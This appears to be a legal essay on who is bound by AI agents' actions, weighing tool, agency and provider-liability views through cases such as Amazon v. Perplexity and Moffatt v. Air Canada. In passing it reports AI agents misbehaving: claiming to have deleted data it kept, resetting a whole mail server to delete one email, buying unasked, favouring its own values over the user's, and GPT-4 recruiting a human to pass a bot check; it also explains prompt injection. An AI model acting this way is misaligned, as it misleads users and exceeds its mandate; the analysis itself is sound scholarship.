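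The usual price of one ether in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin. On 19 April, because of an oversight by Quoine, the program that supplied many of the exchange's orders stopped receiving outside prices and placed no new orders. B2C2's program found too few orders and switched to its fallback price. Quoine's software then calculated that two customers trading on borrowed funds no longer had enough collateral, and it closed their positions by buying ether at the best price available, which was B2C2's. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, when the market value was around 12 bitcoin. Quoine discovered the trades the next day and reversed them, although its own terms described completed orders as irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

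One of Quoine's defences was mistake. In Singapore, as in England, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other party knows it. No human at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

Four of the five judges looked at what the programmer, Boonen, had known and intended. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so its behaviour followed from what he had written. The majority asked whether, at any time from the writing of the program to the trades, he had known, or ought to have known, that another trader would only ever accept the fallback price by mistake, and whether he had meant to take advantage of this. They concluded that he had no such knowledge or purpose and had chosen the price to protect B2C2 if market data failed. They also held that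 the two customers had not been mistaken about a term of the contract, but had only wrongly assumed that the exchange would keep trades close to the market price. Quoine had therefore broken its contract with B2C2 by reversing the trades.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, said the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the circumstances. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, so Mance would not have let B2C2 keep the profit.

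The majority's method suits the instrumentality rule because it looks for the person using the tool. It depends on that person having decided what the tool would do, as Boonen had. Simon Thorley, the trial judge, had stressed that the programs in the case had no minds of their own. He expected the law to develop when courts dealt with artificial intelligence that might be said to have a mind of its own.

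An AI agent can cause difficulties for the majority's test even if it has no mind. The engineers who trained the model behind Ana's assistant did not think about her printer, and the same request might produce a different purchase the next day. The provider may have licensed the model from another company. Ana herself wrote only one sentence. A court would nearly always find that none of them had known anything about a mispriced printer when they did their part. A user could then keep almost any windfall, even from an error the user would have recognised immediately.

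Mance's approach works better for unpredictable programs. Like article 8, it depends on what someone should have realised about the deal itself, and neither requires a programmer to have foreseen the deal. It is harder to deal with an AI agent that writes a note in its reasoning that a price looks like a typing error, but buys anyway. If B2C2 had employed a human trader who noticed the absurd price, agency law would normally have attributed that knowledge to the firm. If the program is only an instrument, it has no knowledge to attribute. A court would have to treat the note as a record that the user could have read, which may be unfair to a user who never sees such notes.

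### Amazon v. Perplexity

In these cases the instrumentality rule binds users to what their programs do. In a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, the same rule protected the provider.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer and includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, describes how the Assistant shops. When a user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site. The browser on the user's computer exchanges data with Amazon. PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit* reports that Amazon's own expert conceded that Perplexity sent no direct requests to Amazon.

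Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in Amazon's store. The argument was largely about the user-agent string, the line of text that identifies a browser to websites. Perplexity chose not to use one that revealed when the Assistant was active, which would have allowed Amazon to block it. According to the complaint, as summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got round it. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the string after Amazon had blocked the Assistant. Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), dated 31 October, told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser, and Amazon sued in November.

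Perplexity's public reply likened software to a tool "like a wrench" and agentic AI to labour that a customer is free to hire, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon sues Perplexity over its Comet browser* (2025). The two comparisons suit different theories. A shop that sells a wrench does not do the repairs made with it, but a hired worker can be an agent with duties and limited authority.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar Californian statute. Under the federal Act it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information, and that this caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney indicated that the decision was close but granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Comet's agent out of the store during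 the lawsuit. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The order never took effect, because she delayed it for seven days and the appeals court then suspended it (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

On appeal, Perplexity argued that none of its computers had ever entered Amazon's. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at the checkout, and said that the Assistant had no intent beyond what the user told it to do. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't navigate a shop by itself, whereas Perplexity had described the Assistant as behaving "like an efficient human shopper". Amazon wanted the court to attribute the Assistant's actions to Perplexity because Perplexity's servers directed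 it. At the hearing in June, according to a report on Stockopedia, an investors' website, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. Another judge, John Hinderaker, asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the injunction on 4 August 2026. Smith started from the wording of the Act, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. That word refers to a person or an organisation, and the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court then considered whether Perplexity was using this tool to enter Amazon's computers. It concluded that the user accessed them, with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity did not enter them merely by receiving screenshots and sending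 instructions.

Earlier cases gave little guidance. In 2016 the same court had held the company Power Ventures liable for causing messages to be sent within Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. Smith pointed out that the court had assumed, without discussion, that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers. A lower court later refused to hold a company liable for a browser extension that passively copied what its users saw on Facebook. Smith acknowledged that the Assistant appears to do more than that.

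The court was also cautious because the Act is mainly a criminal statute, and under the rule of lenity courts resolve genuine ambiguity in such statutes against liability. If Perplexity was breaking into Amazon's computers, its customers might be guilty of helping it, and Smith doubted that Congress meant to expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution. He also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and wrote that an injunction would limit consumer choice.

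Because the appeal concerned a temporary order, the court found only that Amazon was unlikely to win under these two statutes on the evidence then available. Smith expressly declined to establish a new legal regime for AI agents. The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, such as a claim for damages in tort (the law of civil wrongs), and whether Perplexity might, on other facts, control the Assistant closely enough to be the one who enters. Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service.

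McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision as a better precedent than the one it replaced. But the decision supports the tool view less than its language suggests. Even if the Assistant is a tool, it could be the user's or Perplexity's, and the court decided which largely by looking at which computer communicated with Amazon. The law firm Ropes & Gray therefore tells AI companies that their designs carry less risk under the Act if the user's device remains the point of contact. If a provider ran the same assistant in its own data centre, the provider might be the one accessing the site, even though Ana would type the same request and receive the same printer. Some lawyers would avoid this odd result by asking on whose behalf the agent was acting.

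In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman predicts that courts will now examine exactly what providers do to help their users. He says the provider will become the legally relevant actor at some "undefined and currently invisible line". He expects inconsistent judgments and expensive defences as a result.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider. According to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026), it argued that the panel had not deferred to the lower court's findings of fact and had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for potentially destructive AI agents. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court refused on 10 September.

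Amazon then changed its approach. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law than on hacking law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The ruling depended on an account of how those servers worked, so the accusation could reopen the question of access if Amazon proves it.

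Amazon had also begun to block Muse, a shopping agent from Meta, in a wider dispute over whether websites may turn agents away. People who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that its access violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". If the user is the one who enters the store, as the Ninth Circuit held, the user may also be breaking those conditions. Goldman raises this possibility too, asking whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users.

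### What users can foresee and control

A shopper who faces such a claim might object that she had very little to do with how the program behaved, and it does seem odd to describe all of its behaviour as her act. The user of an AI agent states a goal and sees a result, whereas a typist chooses every letter and the two sellers of the book about flies at least knew their own pricing rules. With Comet, the provider's servers send the instructions for the steps in between, and a provider can replace the model that produces them without the user noticing. Few shoppers would expect an assistant to take the first offer it received, as the agents in *Magentic Marketplace* usually did.

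Defenders of the rule can reply that it never depended on foresight. DeMott applied it explicitly to malfunctions that neither designer nor user had anticipated. Few people could explain how their bank's software works either, but they expect to pay the bills it settles for them. The rule also determines only who is bound towards the third party, and it leaves the user free to pursue the provider afterwards. If Ana has to pay for a printer she did not want, because she chose the assistant and the seller had no part in that choice, she may have a claim against the company that provided the assistant.

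I think this reply would persuade most commercial lawyers when two businesses trade through programs they have each chosen and tested. It is weaker for consumers, because a claim against the provider is worth little if the provider's terms exclude it or if a lawyer would cost more than the printer. Users can protect themselves by approving every step, but then they might as well shop without an assistant.

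The reply is weakest where there is no bargain. If an AI agent deletes a stranger's files while running an errand, the stranger never relied on an order or a promise, so the argument about people who disown bad deals does not apply. The user may not have been careless, and only the provider may have been able to prevent the damage. Smith left claims of this kind open. Powell, in a legal article on AI and personhood, expects truly autonomous systems to challenge the rule itself, because they will raise the question of who or what can count as a person in agency law.

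### The printer case

On this view, Ana bought the printer. The assistant was her tool and the order-taking program was the seller's, and under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, or a similar rule elsewhere, the two programs could make a contract without anyone reading it. The assistant had no authority to exceed, because it was a tool. The 150-euro limit was an instruction to Ana's own equipment, and the seller could not see it. She therefore owes 140 euros for the printer and 12 euros a month for the ink.

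Ana's best defence would be a rule like article 8 of the Model Law. She would have to show that she could not reasonably have expected a compulsory subscription, and that the seller knew or should have known this. Her case would be stronger if the seller had displayed the subscription where a person would notice it but a program would probably miss it. If the order looked like any other, the seller can probably rely on it, since other customers accept the same terms knowingly. Section 10 would not help her, because she made no mistake in dealing with the seller's program.

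If she lives in the European Union, she may not need these arguments. Consumers there can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, even if the shop calls the goods non-refundable, and that right does not depend on how they placed the order.

The commission is a matter between Ana and the provider. A tool has no duty of loyalty, so she would have to complain as a customer that the provider sold her a biased or misleadingly described product. The seller could keep her money whether or not that complaint succeeded. Unpacking the printer and printing a page would not ratify the purchase, because the purchase was hers from the start, but it could reduce her refund if she returned the printer.

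## Second view: software can be an agent in the legal sense

Ana's 150-euro limit has no effect on the seller if her assistant is only a tool, but if the assistant were a person, the limit would help decide whether the order bound her. Some lawyers would apply the rules for human assistants to programs, or at least to AI agents, because an AI agent does much the same work. The user sets a goal, and the agent chooses how to reach it, deals with strangers and leaves the user with debts and promises whose details the user never settled.

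A typewriter does none of this, though DeMott compared programs to one in 2006. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers such comparisons out of date, partly because researchers have since found that language models can deceive people and withhold information from them. The comparison also helps little with ordinary mistakes. Desai and Riedl mention a *Washington Post* journalist whose AI agent, OpenAI's Operator, bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery and fees, without asking first. The agent had to judge what price was too high, which isn't obvious even to a person during an outbreak of bird flu. Agency law assesses such judgements by what a reasonable agent would have understood the request to cover.

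### Contracts made by programs

Kolt calls *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), by Samir Chopra and Laurence White, the most comprehensive treatment of the subject. In a 2009 article, Chopra and White proposed using agency law to solve what they called the contracting problem, which is how a program can commit its user to terms the user has never seen. Under the tool view, whatever the program sends is the user's own act. If the program is an agent, it makes the agreement on the user's behalf, and the agreement binds the user only if the program had authority.

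Suppose a trader sets a program to buy at most 1,000 barrels of oil at a time, and it orders 5,000. If the program were only a tool, the trader would owe the price of all 5,000. Under agency law, the order exceeds the program's actual authority, so the seller would have to show apparent authority. That would be easy if the trader had already accepted and paid for several orders of this size, but hard if the order came from a new account. A trader who had behaved as if there were no limit could not escape a losing contract by revealing a secret one. A disadvantage of this view is that sellers would have to be more careful with new customers.

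Agency law also deals better with cases where an AI agent writes in its reasoning that a price looks like a typing error but buys anyway. If the program is legally an agent, its note would count against the user, as a human trader's knowledge would, and the user could not keep the windfall. Attributing knowledge to programs remains difficult, however. Chopra and White spend almost fifty pages on it, and Kolt points out that scientists still cannot reliably establish what a model "knows" or whether it reports this accurately.

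The Restatement requires an agent to be a person, so anyone who wants programs to be agents in the full legal sense has to change that requirement or make programs legal persons. Chopra and White were prepared to make programs legal persons. Desai and Riedl quote them as concluding that, once programs "wield significant amounts of executive power", nothing would be gained by denying them legal personality.

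### Instructions that leave things out

Kolt is less interested in the status of programs than in the problems they share with human agents. In the main example, a user tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, starting with $100,000. The user doesn't specify what to sell, which site to use, how to advertise or which customers to approach. Because decent conduct is harder to measure than profit, the agent could reach the target by dubious methods. Computer scientists call this the alignment problem, where a system pursues the goal it was given but that goal is only part of what people wanted.

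Lawyers have dealt with incomplete instructions for centuries. Agents have to interpret their instructions and sometimes ask for clarification, so Kolt describes authority as a continuing exchange between principal and agent. Some computer scientists have proposed a technical counterpart, an AI agent that remains uncertain about its user's goals and so has a reason to check them. But every question takes up the user's time, and if there are too many, delegating the job may not save any.

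The duty of loyalty fills other gaps. Without it, principals would have to anticipate every conflict of interest and forbid each one in writing. Kolt finds only limited evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own, but notes that profit-making companies build the most advanced ones. One remedy Kolt considers, adapted from a proposal for privacy law, is to presume that an AI agent is disloyal until it can explain how its actions serve the user. An assistant that picked the one printer with a commission attached would then have to explain how that choice served the user.

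Agency law also has rules for agents who delegate work. A human agent may normally appoint a subagent only if the principal seems to have agreed, or in an emergency when the agent cannot reach the principal. The first agent is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. AI agents already delegate. AutoGPT, an early example, could create further agents to help it, and in a test that OpenAI reported in 2023, researchers used GPT-4 to recruit a human worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. The tool view treats the helpers as more equipment, while Kolt can at least ask who may appoint them and whether they must report to the user or only to the agent that appointed them.

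### What computer science leaves out

Riedl and Desai compare an agent's implied authority with value alignment, which is training meant to make a model behave acceptably in situations its instructions don't cover. Developers typically train the model on examples of good answers, then adjust it using ratings of its own answers. Most companies aim for a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. Riedl and Desai find that these aims omit loyalty to the principal and the position of third parties, both of which are concerns of agency law.

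One of their examples of disloyalty involves no bribe. A user wants a phonograph for under $450, and two shops sell the same model, for $300 and $350. The AI agent buys the more expensive one because that shop has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause that fits the values the agent learned in training. The purchase is within the limit and arguably helpful, honest and harmless. But a human agent who spent $50 of a client's money on a good cause without asking would breach their duty.

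The company that deploys an AI agent can also influence it through the system prompt, which contains instructions that the company adds to what the user writes. OpenAI's published rules of February 2025 ranked the platform's instructions first, then developers', then users'. The rules allowed a shop's assistant to decline to sell a competitor's product and offer the shop's own instead. This is reasonable for an assistant that works for the shop. Desai and Riedl argue that if a company secretly gave similar instructions to a shopping assistant that it offered to the public, the assistant would legally be the company's agent and not the user's.

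The second gap concerns third parties, such as sellers. Human agents implicitly guarantee that they have the authority they claim, and if they lack it, the third party can sue them for the loss. Computer scientists' standard model of an agent contains no such guarantee. Restaurants already deal with bots that book tables and resell the reservations. If nobody turns up, the restaurant may not know whom to charge.

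Riedl and Desai think existing online payment systems reduce this gap. A card company confirms that the buyer can pay, refuses orders above the credit limit and can often reverse a mistaken purchase. These checks don't help when an AI agent negotiates or makes promises before anyone asks for a card. Riedl and Desai therefore want developers to extend alignment training so that agents are loyal to their principal and disclose who the principal is.

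### Whose errand the agent is running

In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit relied largely on the fact that the customer's computer, not Perplexity's, communicated with Amazon. Wu's *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (2026) considers this an unstable basis for the law because providers increasingly run AI agents on their own machines. ChatGPT's agent, for example, works on a virtual computer. Wu would instead ask for whom the agent was acting.

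A provider whose agent carries out a user's task would be presumed to have the user's permission to enter the website. The website could rebut this presumption by showing that a particular visit served the provider's own purposes. For example, if a user asks for coffee beans, the provider may process the shop's pages to place the order, but copying the shop's prices to build its own product falls outside the user's task and requires the shop's permission.

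Wu first supports the presumption with an argument by Orin Kerr, a scholar of computer crime. According to Kerr, a website that gives someone an account gives rights to that person and their agents, though an agent's rights cover only the delegated task. Wu also relies on the US Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database for money, against his department's policy. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database and the policy restricted only his purpose. Wu infers that customers who may enter a shop do not lose that right by choosing software the shop dislikes. Wu's third argument is that people should be able to tell whether they are helping to commit a crime without knowing which machine runs their software.

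The exception comes from the "frolic" rule, which DeMott refused to apply to malfunctioning programs. Wu applies it to the provider, which, unlike a program, has purposes of its own. Wu still accepts the Restatement's description of programs as instruments of their users. In this version of the view, the provider holds the user's authority and can exceed it, while the code only carries out the work.

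Based on the court record, Wu finds that Perplexity acted within its users' instructions, since it sent data from the shopping session to its servers only to do what they had asked. Wu does not think that disguising the Assistant as an ordinary browser changes this, because Amazon was blocking a kind of software while its customers' passwords remained valid. Amazon could still close customers' accounts or sue for breach of contract. Amazon also runs a shopping agent, Buy for Me, which orders from other retailers' websites. If any website could make an unwanted agent's access count as hacking by objecting to it, Amazon could face the same claim.

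The test is hard to apply because the website never sees what the user asked for. Wu answers that the website's engineers can study the provider's requests when they reach its servers, and that a lawsuit would reveal the rest. This is realistic for Amazon but less so for a small shop. Wu also relies on what leading providers say they train their models to do, such as OpenAI's December 2025 rule against pursuing "revenue or upsell for OpenAI" as a goal in itself. But a published rule is weak evidence of how a model behaves, and experiments on disloyal recommendations give less reason for confidence.

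Many errands will benefit both the user and the provider. If a provider earns a commission on a purchase that the user requested, the visit was still necessary for the errand, so it would probably pass Wu's test. The user might have a good complaint about the commission, but Wu would leave that to other areas of law.

### Three objections and the problem of consent

Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, accept part of the case for this view. They write that agency doctrine "finally fits" with AI agents, because people give these agents specific tasks, which they rarely did with earlier online platforms. They still argue that AI agents cannot be agents in the legal sense.

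Their first objection is that too many parties are in control. One company trains the model, another may run it, a third builds the product around it, and others supply the tools it uses. The user cannot see or change most of what they do and has no contract with most of them. A brokerage can pressure a human broker but cannot rewrite the broker's reasoning the way a provider can rewrite an AI agent's through training. Outsiders can also influence the agent's reasoning by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read.

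Human agents work in chains too, and Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that the law treats each link as a separate pair of principal and agent. Ana would not need to know who trained the model. If the provider were her agent and the model company its subagent, the provider would be responsible to her for the conduct of both. This reply is much weaker if the program is the agent, since the program did not choose the model company and could not compensate anyone for its mistakes.

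The second objection is that AI agents cannot perform the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. On disclosure, Cheong and colleagues cite an AI agent that assured a researcher it had deleted certain names when they were still in its current session. AI agents are also bad at estimating how much computing they will use, which for one model varied by up to 30 times between runs of the same coding task. Another agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single email, and there is no professional standard of care for judging it, as there would be for a surgeon or a broker. Obedience requires an agent to know who is giving the orders, but in one test an outsider obtained administrator access by copying the owner's display name.

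These failures are good reasons not to trust such programs with much, but they don't show that the programs aren't agents. Oliver broke his duties to the band when he pocketed the advance, but he could still commit it to a date. Cheong and colleagues warn that their examples may soon be outdated. Their more lasting point is that duties are a standard for assessing a human agent's judgement, whereas for a program somebody has to turn each duty into a design requirement in advance. Undivided loyalty might not be desirable, because an AI agent that ignored its provider's safety rules to please its user could do serious harm.

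The third objection is that liability cannot deter a program, which has no money, reputation or freedom to lose. Kolt agrees, and cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's point that solving this by building a program to care about its own money would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Cheong and colleagues add that the rules on employers' liability fit software badly. To decide whether an employer must pay, courts ask whether the employee was acting within the scope of the job. Drunkenness, for example, can fall within it for sailors but not for truck drivers. Software doesn't get drunk or tired, so the cases that mark the boundary for people give little guidance.

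But much of agency law works without deterring the agent. If a manager has apparent authority to book a show, the band is committed whether or not the manager fears a lawsuit. Desai and Riedl also point out that developers can control software in ways that employers cannot control people. A developer can make a program report certain facts to its user and leave it little room to disobey. A payment card with a 150-euro limit would stop a 200-euro order no matter how the assistant interpreted its instructions, although it would not have stopped the order for Ana's printer.

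Agency also requires the agent to agree to act, and a program cannot consent. People build it and start it, as Desai and Riedl observe, and nobody asks whether it is willing. Human agents can show consent just by beginning the work because they could have refused, but a program has no such choice. A better argument for treating software as an agent is that the consent requirement protects people from duties they never accepted, and a program doesn't need that protection. This is a reason to change the rule for software, but it doesn't show that software meets the current rule.

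### Borrowing the rules without the status

Desai and Riedl avoid the problem of consent by giving up the claim that a program is an agent in law. They use agency law "only by analogy", to specify harms to avoid and goals to meet. For example, an assistant sending an urgent document could tell its user before booking that it had chosen a $150 courier because the user had stressed speed and set no price limit. The user could then correct it, much as a principal corrects a human agent who checks in.

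Desai and Riedl also see a danger in giving programs the legal status of agents. When a customer asked Air Canada for a discount that its chatbot had wrongly promised, the airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in 2024, but Desai and Riedl expect companies to keep making such arguments if courts describe programs as independent agents.

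The analogy is limited because a loyalty rule in a training document is not a duty that anybody owes to the user. Desai and Riedl call their approach soft law, meaning expectations that governments do not directly enforce. They hope courts will favour companies that follow good practice, citing eBay, which spent almost $20 million a year on trust and safety, including work against counterfeits, and won a lawsuit brought by the jeweller Tiffany. That may encourage providers to behave well, but it does not give a customer a claim to an undisclosed commission.

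Wu's version keeps more of agency law because it applies the rules to the provider. A company can agree to act for someone, owe duties and pay damages, so the objections about consent and deterrence are much weaker. But few providers will volunteer to be their customers' agents. Cheong and colleagues would even have providers state clearly that their products owe users no duty of loyalty. Such a statement would be honest, but if it were enough to remove the duty, any provider could avoid the duty by making it. Courts normally look at how a relationship works as well as what the contract calls it, so a company that advertises an assistant that shops "for you" might still owe the duty.

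### The printer case

On this view, the order binds Ana only if the assistant had authority to place it. Her request gave it implied authority to choose the brand, the shop and the delivery date. The subscription is different because it commits her to a monthly charge, and the first instalment takes the total over her limit. A reasonable assistant would probably have asked her before accepting it, so the assistant probably had no actual authority to do so. The seller offered the printer only with the ink, so the whole purchase was unauthorised.

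Because the seller never saw the limit, it could rely on apparent authority. If Ana had linked the assistant to her account at the shop and paid for earlier orders without complaint, the seller would have a good argument that the assistant had authority to make ordinary purchases, but a weaker one for her first subscription. If this was the assistant's first order there, the seller would have little evidence of authority beyond the assistant's own statements, which are not enough. The seller's order-taking program would also count as an agent. A court could treat that program's records of Ana's past orders as the seller's own knowledge, so it would not matter that no employee believed anything about her.

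Printing a page would not ratify the purchase if Ana did not yet know about the subscription and had no reason to look into it. A leaflet about monthly ink deliveries on top of the printer would make it harder for her to argue that she had no such reason. Once she knows the terms, she must ratify both the printer and the ink subscription or neither. If she goes on printing for a month, she has probably accepted both.

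The commission went to the provider, and the program gained nothing. If the provider is Ana's agent, it has breached the duty of loyalty unless she agreed after learning the important facts. A line in its terms of service is unlikely to be enough to show that she did. If there was a breach, she could claim the commission even if she liked the printer. If only the program is her agent, she has no one to claim it from under these rules.

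The seller has a similar problem if Ana does not have to pay. A human assistant who claimed authority that Ana had not given would owe the seller compensation. The shopping assistant has no money, so the seller would need a legal reason to make the provider pay.

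## Third view: the company behind the software acts

If the printer order does not bind Ana, the seller has only a claim against a program that has no money. Many lawyers would instead make a claim against the company that built or deployed the assistant. On this view, the order is the company's act, or at least one it must answer for.

The company makes most of the relevant choices. A provider picks or trains the model, writes the standing instructions and decides when the assistant should stop and ask. It also collects the fees and any commissions, and it can usually prevent errors more cheaply than its users. Suppose an assistant places a million orders a year and gets one in a thousand wrong, at an average cost of 150 euros. If users bear the loss, each of the thousand people affected loses too little to justify a lawsuit and sees only one error. The provider can see all thousand errors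 and may be able to prevent most of them with one change to the software. Paying for every error would cost it 15 cents an order, which it could add to its price. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi similarly argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of accidents in general should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply.

"The company" can mean the provider or the deployer. An airline that puts a chatbot on its website is the deployer, and if a software firm supplied the program, that firm is the provider. Google is both the provider and the deployer of the summaries in its search engine. When the two are separate companies, each has reason to blame the other.

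### Shadow principals

Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, makes the argument about control in terms of agency law. The user is the visible principal, but the companies that design, build and market an AI agent continue to influence what it does while it works for the user. Lee calls these companies shadow principals and describes their influence as persistent, extensive and obscured, though incomplete. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, apply the term to platforms and advertisers as well as developers.

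Agency law has a rule for hidden principals, which binds the band even when Oliver hires its van in his own name. But the rule applies only if he made that particular deal for the band. A provider whose assistant slightly favours shops that pay commission has not ordered any particular printer, and it may influence millions of purchases without being a party to any. Lee finds that agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with such a company, and that the company's presence undermines the law's aims.

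Lee would keep the framework but adapt the existing rules. Because the developer has only partial influence, the argument better supports holding the developer responsible alongside the user than treating the purchase as the developer's alone.

### Programs without intentions

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) addresses a different gap. Many legal rules depend on what somebody knew or intended. In the United States, for example, a newspaper that publishes a falsehood about a public figure is liable only if it knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. Current programs do not have intentions as humans do, so a company might escape such rules by giving the work to a program.

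Ayres and Balkin would close the gap with two methods that courts already use. Courts can ascribe an intention, as they do when someone acts knowing that this is practically certain to injure somebody. Or they can disregard intention and compare the conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, as they do in negligence cases. Under either method, the people and companies behind the program would bear the consequences. A company could not lower its duty of care by replacing a human with software. A company whose program manages clients' savings would owe them the same high standard of care as a human adviser in a position of trust.

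Liability sometimes depends on what a human speaker actually knew, and with good reason, since people who fear liability for honest mistakes may keep quiet about matters of public interest. Ayres and Balkin see no such reason to protect a program, which has no liberty to lose and cannot be frightened into silence. But the program's provider can fear liability, and might respond to a strict standard by making the program refuse harmless requests.

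Ayres and Balkin's main example is a language model that invents crimes when someone asks about a named person. They compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because it does not investigate anything before it answers. The designers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable care in choosing the training material, filtering the output, testing for risks and updating the system. They would also have to warn users, but a warning would not excuse poor design. If one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third offers it to the public, each owes a duty that fits its role. Users have duties too, and a person who publishes the invented crimes without checking them can be liable for defamation.

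This approach would not make a provider pay for every mistake. It works best for harms that courts already judge by a standard of reasonable care, and less well where a claim requires a guilty mind. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when courts should treat a program's conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose, without making the program a legal person.

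### Air Canada's chatbot

Air Canada called its chatbot a separate legal entity when defending itself against a small claim from Jake Moffatt, who had needed a flight to his grandmother's funeral. The chatbot on the airline's website told him he could book at the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Its answer included a link to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the journey. Air Canada refused him a refund, although it admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", according to Business Law Today.

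The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal treated Moffatt's case as negligent misrepresentation. According to the Canadian law firm Lerners, such a claim requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reliance on the statement and a resulting loss. The airline argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, held that the chatbot was part of the website and saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site more than another. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, according to the lawyer Thompson (2024) in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*.

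The ruling does not bind other courts. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls it an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The ruling also depends on a finding that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might defeat a similar claim. Careful testing would be less likely to protect the company if the customer could show that the chatbot's answer was a term of the contract, because a company normally has to keep its contracts however careful it has been.

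### Google's search summaries

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries it places above search results. According to the security expert Schneier (2026) in *AI and Liability*, the court did not accept that users can check the answers, or that they generally know not to trust AI blindly. It regarded the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

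Schneier explains the ruling with an old distinction between carriers and publishers. A newspaper is liable for what it prints because it chooses the words, whereas a telephone company only carries its customers' words and is not liable for them. A list of links to other people's pages is closer to the telephone company's service, but a summary rewrites what those pages say, so Schneier compares it to a newspaper article. A company that paid human writers for the same text would be liable for their errors, and Schneier warns that exempting AI would reward companies for replacing people.

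If the ruling stands, it could be very expensive for Google. Tests found mistakes in about 10% of the summaries, and Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year. Schneier calculates from these figures that Google produces 16,000 false summaries a second. His figure assumes that every search produces a summary, so the true number must be lower. Most errors are harmless, but Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, is suing Google in Ontario because a summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

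A court in the US state of Georgia ruled in favour of OpenAI in 2025. ChatGPT had wrongly told a journalist that Mark Walters was accused of embezzling from a foundation. The journalist realised within about an hour and a half that this was false. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) attributes the outcome to the journalist's role, because he chose the question and judged the answer, and so remained the one who decided. People who use a search engine have less opportunity to do this, because the summary appears whether or not they asked for one. The two countries' defamation laws also differ, so the cases do not directly contradict each other.

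### Mobley v. Workday

Air Canada and Google used the programs in their own businesses. Workday supplies hiring software to other companies, and a lawsuit against it will help determine how far a provider is responsible for what happens when customers use its software.

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and has been turned down every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday argued that the anti-discrimination statutes did not cover it, because it only sells software.

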